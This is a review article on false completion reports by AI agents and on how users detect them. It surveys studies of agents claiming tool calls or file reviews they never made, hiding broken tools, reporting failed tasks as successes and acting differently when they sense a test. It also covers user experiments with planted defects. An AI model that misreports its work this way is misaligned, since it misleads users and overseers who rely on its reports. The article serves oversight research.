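# How users detect, or fail to detect, false reports of completed actions by AI agents

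## What is a false completion report, and what can the user check it against?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools, for example to search files, send email, edit code or run tests. At the end, it writes the user a message about what it did. This message, the work report, is sometimes wrong about plain facts, such as whether an email was sent. A false completion report is a work report that presents an action or a task as completed when the record of the agent's actions, or the state of the files and mailboxes afterwards, shows that it was not. Researchers call this and closely related problems execution misrepresentation, inaccurate self-reporting, overclaiming or unfaithful reporting, among other names, though these terms don't cover exactly the same cases.

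### One invoice, from request to report

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to email the March invoice to Dana at Harlow and file a copy. The model can only produce text, so to act, it writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Separate software, called the harness, reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. A request and its result together make up one tool call.

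If nothing goes wrong, the agent needs about four tool calls to email the March invoice to Dana and save a copy in the client's folder. It searches the file store, which returns the invoice's location. It looks up Dana's address. It calls the mail tool with the address, a subject line and the attachment, and receives a message identifier. It copies the file into the client's folder and receives a confirmation. Then it writes, "I've emailed the March invoice to Dana and saved a copy in the Harlow folder."

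The model generates that last sentence, like all its text, from its context. That context includes the results of the four calls, which normally lead the model to report accurately, but in a plain harness nothing checks the sentence against them before the user reads it.

The user has the work report and perhaps a trace, which is whatever the interface displays of the agent's steps, often logged actions mixed with the agent's own commentary. The harness has the execution log, which records every call, its arguments and its result. The mail service has the message. Google's *REST Resource*, the reference page for Gmail's message records, lists fields including an identifier that never changes, a thread identifier and a set of labels. The record exists whether or not the agent mentions the email.

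None of this proves that Dana has the invoice. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the internet standard for mail transfer, requires a server that has answered with a success code to deliver the message or properly report the failure to do so. The code therefore shows that a server accepted the message. A bounce can arrive an hour after the agent has finished, so the agent can truthfully report that it sent the invoice, but the log doesn't show that Dana received it.

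### How the same sentence can be false

In each row below, the user reads the identical report: invoice emailed, copy saved.

| What went wrong | What the execution log holds | What the mailbox and folder hold |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never called the mail tool | No mail call | No sent message |
| The mail service rejected the attachment | A mail call that returned an error | No sent message |
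| The agent sent the email and skipped the copy | A mail call, no copy call | A sent message, no file in the folder |
| The agent attached February's invoice | A successful mail call, with February's file among its arguments | A sent message with the wrong attachment |
| A second agent, asked to do the filing, replied "filed" and did nothing | The request to the second agent and its reply; no copy call in the second agent's own log | A sent message, no file in the folder |

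The top row is a fabricated action, the narrowest kind of false completion report, in which the agent claims a tool call it never made. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) gives examples from real coding sessions. In one, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the only commands it had run were text searches over the test files. In another, the agent reported pushing changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push.

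When a tool call fails, the model may not see the error. The Model Context Protocol is a standard that connects models to tools, and its documentation's *Errors* page distinguishes two kinds of error. A tool error comes back as an ordinary result with an error flag, and the model reads it. A protocol error is a response the model never sees. If the mail tool returns a tool error and the agent still writes "emailed", the report contradicts text that was in the model's context. After a protocol error, the software around the model may have a record of the failure that was missing from the model's context.

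Users commonly complain that agents report a whole job as done when they have finished only part of it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) catalogues agent failures described in Reddit posts. One poster found that one of 15 files had not changed, although the agent had reported the update. The new function was there, but nothing called it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analyses logged sessions between developers and coding agents, found that agents also reported uploads, tests and deployments as complete when they were partial or unverified.

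A real action on the wrong object is harder to detect because much of the evidence is genuine. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an agent had to update a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of code changes into a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The user objected because the pull request still showed conflicts. The paper classifies this as overstated completeness because the requested branch never received the work, which is also fair, since the kinds of false report overlap.

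In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed agents with working email accounts for two weeks. One researcher asked an agent belonging to someone else to delete an email containing a fictional password. The agent had no tool for deleting mail, so after a long exchange, and with the researcher's approval, it reset its local mail set-up and claimed that the secret was gone. The owner then checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. The reset had locked the agent out of its own mail but had not deleted the provider's copy.

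The remaining case is a claim passed on from a subagent, an agent to which the main agent hands part of the job. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, its model Claude Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims to users without verifying them. In the invoice case, the main agent asked a subagent for a filed copy and got the answer "filed", so the main agent's log agrees with its report. Someone has to open the subagent's log or the folder to find the error. Smyth and colleagues had to gather subagents' session records, which were stored separately, before they could tell which files a team of agents had read.

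### Omissions, bad work and the question of intent

An agent that emails an invoice but fails to file the copy can admit that the filing failed, say only "I've emailed the invoice", or claim that it did both. Smyth and colleagues distinguished these three kinds of response in a test where agents had to review collections of files and the tool calls showed which files had gone unread. They labelled them admission, omission and explicit overclaim, and classed the last two as misleading. That grouping makes sense for users, since both kinds of message hide the gap from them. Only the overclaim is a false completion report as defined here, though a bare "Done" in answer to a two-part request also counts, because it asserts that both parts were completed.

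Most omissions from a report are unimportant. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median session contained 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. A report that listed every file search would be useless. An omission matters when the agent did not carry out part of the request and the report leaves that out.

A false report also differs from bad work honestly described. If the March invoice has the wrong total and the agent emails it to Dana and reports exactly that, the user has a problem, but the report is true. The reverse happens as well. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent created four to-do files correctly and then reported that the number of pending items had gone from six to 14, when it was ten. (A wrong count of this sort is an unfaithful report in their terms without being a false claim of completion, and so are the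 faulty technical explanations they include, which makes their category the wider one.)

Faulty work and false reports are harder to separate when the agent makes a claim about an outcome. One agent in the same study added code to set up missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist before other components needed them. The agent had made the edit, but the routine it relied on discarded every instruction it should have run, and the user got the same errors after a restart. The report was false as well as the code being faulty, because the agent claimed a working result that the end state contradicted. If it had written "I added the set-up calls but have not run them", the report would have been accurate despite the faulty code.

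The definition does not require that the agent meant to deceive. A log can show that no mail call took place, but not why the report mentions one, and a user who believes the report is equally badly off whatever the reason. Smyth and colleagues likewise test only whether the agent did the work it reported.

False reports can also come from the software around the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied 13 agents working with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. If a model wrote a tool request and a final answer together, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the request. The answer could then state a result the model had only predicted. Of 469 runs in which a commercial model made no tool call, 462 had this form. One open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B, issued tool calls in 61% of runs under this harness and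 in 93.5% through its native calling interface. The models are old and the harness was custom-built, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products, but the mechanism shows that a false report doesn't require an intent to deceive. The user doesn't need to know the cause to decide whether to phone Dana, though anyone repairing the agent does.

### Three things to consult, and who writes them

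The user can read the work report in seconds, and it is the only one of the three sources they get without asking. But the model writes the report, so it isn't independent evidence that the work was done.

In the trace, the harness writes the execution log, with lines such as "mail tool called, result: message identifier", and the model writes lines such as "Now I'll send the invoice". If an interface renders both in the same style, the user may mistake a stated intention for a completed action. The four calls for the invoice are quick to read, but 59 actions take considerable work, and the reader has to know what a successful call looks like. Even a complete log only shows the mail service's response and can't confirm that the invoice is in Dana's inbox.

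The end state is how things stand once the agent has finished, as recorded by the system it acted on, such as the mail service, the file system or the website. To check the invoice, the user opens the Sent folder, opens the attachment, and looks in the client's folder, which takes perhaps a minute. Other checks take more work; the user with the missing tables, for example, had to restart a server. Some actions leave no end state to check. If the agent says it compared the invoice with the contract before sending, no file changes, and the user can find out only from the log whether it opened the contract.

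None of these studies measured how long such checks take users. The nearest figures come from Yang and colleagues, who followed cases in which a user challenged a false or unsupported claim and the agent admitted the fault. Resolving these cases took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). These figures include repairs as well as checks, but exclude the time users spent reading and thinking between messages.

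In older research on interfaces, feedback is the information a system returns about what an action did, such as the copy appearing in the folder. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who wrote on design, used the term "gulf of evaluation" for the effort it takes a person to work out what state a system is in and whether it matches what they wanted. A work report seems to save the user that effort. If the report is false, finding out what happened takes as much effort as before, and the user has less reason to try.

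Error discoverability is how easily a user can find an error with the information and effort available. A user can easily discover February's invoice by opening the attachment, but cannot discover it from the report alone. Mittal and colleagues came close to measuring discoverability when they had 73 experienced users read short scenarios and rate, from one to five, how easy each failure would be to notice. These ratings are opinions and may differ from what the same users would catch. Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches its reliability. A user is poorly calibrated if they never open the Sent folder although the agent often fails, or if they open it after every email although the agent has never failed.

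Work on calibration, including John Lee and Katrina See's standard account of trust in automation, developed around machines whose engineers decided which sensor drove which light. Such a light can mislead, but it follows a fixed rule, and a person can learn the rule or trace the wiring. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that language-model agents lack this designed link, because an agent's plan, running commentary and final summary are all text generated by the same process they describe. No designer chose the content of the sentence about Dana's invoice, or which tool result, if any, it would depend on.

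## How often do agents report work they did not do?

Published rates of false reporting range from almost nothing to more than 95%, mostly because researchers divide by different totals. Some divide by all reports, others only by failed tasks or by runs in which the researchers deliberately broke a tool. An agent that fails one task in ten and reports half of its failures as successes reports falsely on 50% of failed tasks but on 5% of all tasks. A user who sees a message that says "Done" needs to know what share of such messages are false. If this agent also reports all its successes as done, 100 tasks produce 95 such messages, of which five, or about 5.3%, are false.

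### Reviews with unread files

OverclaimBench, a test suite that Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026, measures false reports about reading. The agent gets a folder of files and an ordinary request: turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security problems, review an infrastructure configuration, or decide whether a payments service is ready to ship. The user also asks the agent to report how it scoped its review. The researchers did not break any tools, and each collection fits within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so an agent could have read everything.

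Twelve models attempted each of the five tasks 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs. The eight commercial models worked in their makers' own command-line tools. The four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The researchers counted a file as opened if the tool results contained at least one line that occurs nowhere else in the collection. Seeing the file's name in a directory listing didn't count. An agent could get credit for a long file after seeing only its first line, and skimming an opened file never counted against it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of unopened files and classed the run as an overclaim, an omission or an admission.

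Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They explicitly claimed a full review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. Counting both false claims and omissions, agents misled the user in 80.4% of incomplete runs, or 54.6% of all runs. They made an explicit false claim in 35.9% of all runs. Omitting the gap is a worse fault here than in most work reports because the user had asked what the review covered.

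The models differ a good deal, both in how often they mislead and in how they do it. These are the counts for eight of the twelve:

| Model | Runs with unread files | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
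| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 have nearly the same misleading share, but Fable 5 almost always claimed to have read everything, while Grok-4.6 mostly didn't say whether it had. If only explicit claims count as false completion reports, Grok-4.6 has the lowest rate of the twelve models, at 9.8% of incomplete runs, and Fable 5 has nearly the highest, at 73.6%. Any ranking of models by honesty therefore depends on whether silence counts as misleading.

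In both the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more candid about gaps. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required or forbade subagents. Requiring them raised the share of runs that covered every file but did not make the reports more candid. When a delegated review stayed incomplete, the agent hid the gap in its final message in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

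To test whether the files that agents skipped mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each collection and counted how many each agent reported. Agents that had opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Agents that falsely claimed to have opened every file missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times the rate. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, though their users at least knew that the review was partial. Whether an agent reported a defect depended almost entirely on whether it had read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence had reached their context and 1.8% otherwise.

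I don't expect an agent asked to send an invoice to lie about having sent it at anything like these rates, and Smyth and colleagues warn against extending the rates to agent tasks in general.

The collections are large and deeply nested because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and the tasks were refined mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

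### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring an everyday rate. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between developers and coding agents, took one work report from each session that had one, and kept the 435 that fell within the study's scope. One author compared every report with the requests and tool records that preceded it, and a second verified the judgments. In 162 reports, or 37.24%, they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Of those reports, 62 contained one such claim, 43 two, and 57 three or more.

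This rate is a share of all sampled reports, including those on work that went well. The rate per claim is lower. Roughly a fifth of the 2,356 individual claims used to test Yang and colleagues' automatic detector were unfaithful, judging by the detector's published precision and recall.

Many of those claims concern something other than whether the agent did the work. To sort them into kinds, the researchers used a separate sample of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded. (The shares below add up to slightly more than 100%, since one claim can belong to several categories.)

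Overstated success accounts for 235 of the 339 claims, or 69.3%. In one session, the agent rebuilt a plugin, started it on its own with a mock client in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that it should start normally. When the user tried it in the real program, it hung, because the agent's test had not exercised the services that the plugin needed. In the largest group within this category, 110 claims, the agent reported that a job was complete when an identifiable part of it was missing.

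Misreported observations make up 13.3%. In one case, an agent ran a linter, a program that checks code for errors and style problems, and filtered the output down to a summary line that listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same summary line can appear even when there are warnings.

In 8.3% of the claims, the agent cited real evidence that was about something else. One agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result was for an older version, and the new build had not yet started.

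The remaining category, faulty technical explanations, accounts for 12.4% and is the least related to whether the work was done. One agent said a message was missing because the tool never prints it in dry-run mode, which previews changes without making them. The user then produced dry-run output that contained the message.

Only 13 claims, or 3.8%, misreported what the agent had done, and even these could be partly true. One agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, including a chart button. It had built the tooltip and imported it into the button's file, but had never attached it to the button. On this evidence, a user who looks only for invented actions will miss most of the problems in coding reports.

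The 3.8% is a share of disputed claims, though, and may well understate how often agents invent actions. A claim entered the sample only if a user objected and the agent conceded. Users object when a plugin hangs or a button does nothing, but they have much less reason to question a made-up test run if the code seems to work.

The 37.24% figure doesn't depend on users noticing anything, but it has other limits. SWE-chat covers developers who chose to log their sessions in public repositories, and sessions whose output they abandoned may have left no log. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for the whole collection.

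### Failures that agents reported as successes

In a simulated shop or airline, a program can compare the final state of the database with the correct one, so researchers know which tasks failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used this method to study 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests from a simulated customer. The agents, from eight model families, failed 1,730 tasks. In 616 of those failures (35.6%), the closing message claimed success. In another 43.5%, the agent said it could not finish or handed the customer over. The closing messages in the remaining failures were too ambiguous to classify.

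The 616 false successes make up 6.2% of all runs, but the rate differs sharply between domains. In the airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in a little under half of their failed runs, or about 10% of all runs in those two domains. If agents also claimed success in every successful run there, about 12% of their success claims were false.

False claims made up 3% of failures in the telecom domain, or 15 cases. Telecom is the only domain in which the simulated customer can also check the state of things instead of relying on the agent. The result is consistent with the idea that agents make fewer false claims when a second party can check, but Advani makes no causal claim. With only one such domain, the effect of the second party can't be separated from the other differences between phone troubleshooting and tasks like changing a flight.

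The share of failures that models reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. When Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely reported success, it tended to reason that the action should have worked, and did not check whether it had.

Advani sorted the closing messages with text patterns such as "successfully" or "has been" followed by a verb, and human readers agreed with the result in 91.5% of a sample of 200. However, the benchmark scores each task as a whole, so an agent that correctly cancelled one booking and said so could still be counted as a false success if it got another part of the task wrong. The figures are therefore better evidence about claims that a whole request is complete than about claims that a single action was done.

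The same study includes a second benchmark, AppWorld, where agents carry out errands in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. Here an agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" into a status field, so there is no need to interpret its prose. Among 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, agents had written "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%. This percentage doesn't cover all failures, because Advani left out runs without a status and two agent designs that always wrote "success" on finishing. The status from those two designs gave no information about whether a task had succeeded. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, so the figure is weak evidence about current products.

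### Tools that cannot work

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, removed the possibility of success. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which a tool was broken or missing, or a file was absent or useless, and looked at whether the agent told the user. They borrow the term "upward deception" from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors, and define it as

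Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

where g is the user's goal, R is the final report, τ is the full record of what the agent did, and Φ is 1 if the evidence shows that the agent achieved the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The inequality holds only when the report indicates success and the record shows failure. Despite the name, the formula contains nothing about intent.

| Obstacle | What the researchers counted | Average over 11 models | Lowest and highest model |
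|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files does not work | Agent answers without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1), 97.5% (Kimi-k2) |
| The attached file does not contain the answer | Agent answers without reporting the problem | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama-3.1-405B), 90.0% (Kimi-k2) |
| The file is unreadable, and a similarly named one sits beside it | Agent uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama-3.1-405B), 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
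| The agent has no download tool | Agent does not report the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0% (Gemini-2.5-Pro), 97.5% (two models) |
| The file to download does not exist | Agent does not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5), 82.5% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |

Every run in this table met an obstacle, so the percentages measure how agents behave after something goes wrong, not how often that happens. Most of the percentages also count agents that leave out the problem without making a false claim about it. For example, an agent that answers a multiple-choice question without mentioning that it never opened the file has misled the user, even though it hasn't claimed a tool call.

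A stricter count in the same experiments measures something closer to a fabricated action. The agent wrote its own file and presented it as the download in 22.3% of the runs without a download tool and in 45.0% of those where the file did not exist. The count excludes cases where the reply or the file gave any hint that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 also often wrote such files, but it labelled them as synthetic, so its rate was 5% in the first setting and zero in the second.

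The wording of the request greatly affected how often agents reported failures. Many of the tasks with unreadable or unhelpful files required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. A rigid format leaves the agent no obvious place to mention a problem. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but 25% to 50% of failures still went unreported. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

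### What the developers' own tests show

Smyth and colleagues cite several earlier investigations that confirmed models were claiming actions they had never taken. In one of these, from April 2025, the AI research organisation Transluce examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. Developers now test for this behaviour and publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.

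Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, describes a test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in which a model has to summarise a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary in 65.2% of cases, Fable 5 in 4.6% and Opus 4.8 in 3.7%.

That is a large improvement, but it seems at first to conflict with OverclaimBench, where Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. The two evaluations probably measure different abilities. A model can report a failing test by repeating the error message in the session, but an unopened file produces no message, so the agent has to keep track of what it has not done. If this is right, a low rate of false reports about failing tests gives a user little assurance about skipped work.

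Public information about OpenAI's latest models is less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has separate sections on deception in coding and on a broken search tool, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has a section called "Blocker Deception". Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report by the technology site The New Stack that OpenAI's own tests found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen doesn't give the rate or the point of comparison, so the rise could be from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%, which would call for different reactions. Between the September and November releases, OpenAI reportedly cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites The New York Times as reporting that the model had not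 met safety standards.

The rates in system cards are also uncertain because models increasingly recognise tests. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) highlights a figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The model appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let that shape a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gives little indication of how this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models report more carefully when they suspect a test, users will see false reports more often than the system cards suggest.

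### Why training may produce false reports

The usual explanation starts with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Suppose the task is to review 200 files and the grader reads only the final message. In one attempt, the model reads all 200 files and says so. In another, it reads 40 but claims to have read all 200. In a third, it reads 40 and says so. The grader can't tell the first two apart and may well give the third a lower score. Over many tasks, this scoring teaches the model to claim full coverage without teaching it to read all the files.

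Reinforcement learning for agents often gives one score for a whole attempt, so a false sentence in an otherwise good attempt is rewarded along with the rest. Smyth and colleagues treat the evidence a grader sees and the detail of its feedback as separate design choices, because a grader could inspect the full record and still return a single score.

They also offer another explanation, in which no grader ever rewards a false report. If the training tasks were short enough that the model always did the work, it would have earned the same scores whether it was learning to report only work it had done or to report the work as done regardless. The difference would appear only later, on long and tedious jobs. On this account, even a perfectly accurate grader could leave the problem in place unless the training tasks were hard enough to expose it.

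Smyth and colleagues say they did not test whether training pressure causes overclaiming. The most direct support they cite comes from OpenAI, which attributed o3's misstatements about what it had done to graders that gave high scores to work that only looked successful. OpenAI had access to the training process, which outside researchers lack, but this is still a developer's diagnosis of one model.

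Yang and colleagues also describe a clear example of this mechanism in a related setting. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict what tools would return began to insert assurances of success into its predictions. Its scores from an automatic judge rose, but its accuracy did not. In another experiment they cite, the judge was harder to sway, and persuasive boilerplate with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

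The evidence on whether false claims are more common on harder tasks is also mixed. If agents make false claims because real work takes effort, they should do so most often on hard tasks. Smyth and colleagues report that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found cheating concentrated on its hardest tasks. In AppWorld, however, Advani found that agents claimed success in 88.2% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. Both results can be true, because agents fail fewer easy tasks, but effort alone doesn't explain the AppWorld pattern.

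Training can't be the whole cause. Guo and colleagues tested three models with and without a fixed answer format, and each model's rate of unreported failure differed by 22.5 to 40 points between the two conditions, even though its training was the same. They suggest that agents also treat a tool error as minor because it arrives as one more line of text, with no instruction on what to do next. Gurram's study of tool-using agents showed that some false reports come from the harness.

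Attempts to train the behaviour away have had mixed results. OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Guo and colleagues credit mitigations of this sort for GPT-5's perfect score on tests involving files that did not exist. Yet the same model failed to report a missing download tool in 72.5% of runs and a broken reading tool in 62.5%. The GPT-5.6 models, released after OpenAI introduced this training, misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the training had no effect on this kind of task or reduced the rate from a higher one, because they have no version of GPT-5.6 without the training for comparison.

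## How likely are users to notice, according to experiments?

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe an experiment that directly measures how often users notice an agent's false reports. Such an experiment would be easy to design. Researchers would give people an agent that does most of its work properly, put a false sentence such as "I've emailed the invoice" into some of its reports, leave the log and mailbox unchanged, and count how many people notice. The closest studies used something other than a false report, such as faulty code or a slanted recommendation, and in some of them nobody asked the participants to look for errors. The share of errors that people caught ranges from under 3% to 75%, so it matters what each study counted.

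### Three items in the trace, two in the cart

The closest case arose by accident in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve employees of a large technology firm using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its interface describes the agent's steps in one panel and shows the live browser in another. Participants asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in their cart, and one of them added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The text listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

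The researchers call this text the log, but here it counts as a trace because it interleaves the agent's actions with summaries of them. So this participant looked at something more detailed than a closing message, and it misled them. This happened in one of nine completed runs of the pizza task, and nine runs are far too few to give a rate.

Another task asked how much a family with children aged five and two would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent brought it up and one because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

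A user who takes the total for the result of a lookup has a false idea of what the agent did, even though estimating a price is not the same as fabricating an action. The third task is more like the unread files in OverclaimBench. Participants asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and in most of the incorrect runs the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although its heading was visible. One participant saw that the list had five of the six recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". An experiment that counts only complaints will miss people like this one, who notice an error but don't object to it.

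Across the three tasks, 16 of 31 completed runs ended with a wrong result, even though a person could step in. Four participants paid more attention to the final result than to the trace, and four checked only when something in the output looked unlikely. Three had doubts about how the agent was working but dismissed them. One of these three trusted the agent even after noticing that it was not on the aquarium's official website and saying that this rather defeated the purpose.

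Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had participants run all three tasks at once, which probably made errors easier to miss than if they had been watching only one. People also said they would want to use such an agent this way. The team later tested redesigned displays, but participants in this first study used an ordinary one.

### Conversations that felt fine

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) studied a larger set of failures in *GAUGE*. Three lay raters, who did not know whether the agent had done what the customer wanted, scored 150 conversations from tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Advani counted false claims of success. The panel gave 40 conversations a satisfaction score of at least five out of seven. The agent had failed the task in 23 of them (57.5%).

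That percentage should be compared with the failure rate across all 150 conversations, which was 57.3% because the researchers had chosen a sample with many failures. A high satisfaction score therefore gave no indication of whether the agent had done the job. The raters also scored how helpful the agent seemed, which is closer to whether it did the work, but 63.3% of the conversations with high helpfulness scores were failures too.

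In one of these conversations, the agent told the customer it had made both requested changes to an order, when it had made only one. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7.

The researchers also deliberately handicapped an agent in several ways. One version had to stop after six steps, before it could act, so it completed none of its tasks. Each turn of its conversation still read as helpful, and the panel gave it an average rating of 4.64, the second highest of the agent's twelve versions.

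These results don't measure how often users detect false reports, because Bodhwani and colleagues asked raters how the conversations came across, not whether they contained errors. The raters also had no order of their own at stake and no account page to check, whereas a real customer would eventually receive the wrong parcel. The result does show that someone who only reads the conversation can't be relied on to sense that a report is false.

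### Faulty code behind passing checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors and recorded how each participant responded. Their study is the best available measurement of how often people catch a failure in work that an agent presents as finished. However, it tests flawed work that passes checks, not reports of actions the agent never took.

The 36 participants were between 19 and 35 and knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions for software a gym might run, such as one that totals members' charges and one that builds a waiting list. Two of the six functions were correct. Two had a blatant defect, such as returning nothing, and failed the automatic checks, with a comment that pointed out the problem. The other two had a silent defect, meaning that they broke one of the stated requirements but passed the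 checks.

Participants could reread the requirements, inspect and edit the code, run it on examples of their own and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before handing a function over, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Because nobody could move on with a failing function, the study has no comparable catch rate for the blatant defects. It does have one for the silent defects: participants resolved 28 of 71, or 39.4%. (There should have been 72, but one person did nothing on their last task.)

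One planted silent defect was in the function for members' charges, which ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could catch this by reading the code closely or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have produced a zero balance but didn't. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it.

Dissanayake's team traced all 71 cases through the steps that lead to a repair:

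| What the participant did | Cases | What happened in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 | 6 relied on the required tests alone |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 made only generic checks; 2 fixed the defect by another route |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 examined a plausible but unrelated risk |
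| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 recognised it but did not fix it |

The 26 people in the last row and two who used another route repaired the defect, for a total of 28. Another four noticed it but failed to repair it, so 32 of 71 people (45%) noticed the defect.

Participants went beyond the required tests in more than nine cases out of ten, and few of the misses came from people who made no extra checks. The largest share of misses came from checks that were unlikely to find the problem, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. Five people had the evidence on their screen but didn't see what it meant.

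Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had caught the defect. After each task, they rated how sure they were that the solution met all the requirements, on a scale from one to five. They gave a four or five in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where a silent defect remained. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

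Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions worked better. Their ratings averaged 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. However, the ratings were useful only for comparing a person's own answers with each other, because people who generally rated themselves higher did not check more than others.

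Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that gap is the time spent repairing the defect and testing the repair. In resolved cases, participants spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 42.5% in missed cases, which would fit with stopping more to read and think. The study also recorded gaze, heart and breathing measures, but none reliably distinguished resolved cases from missed ones.

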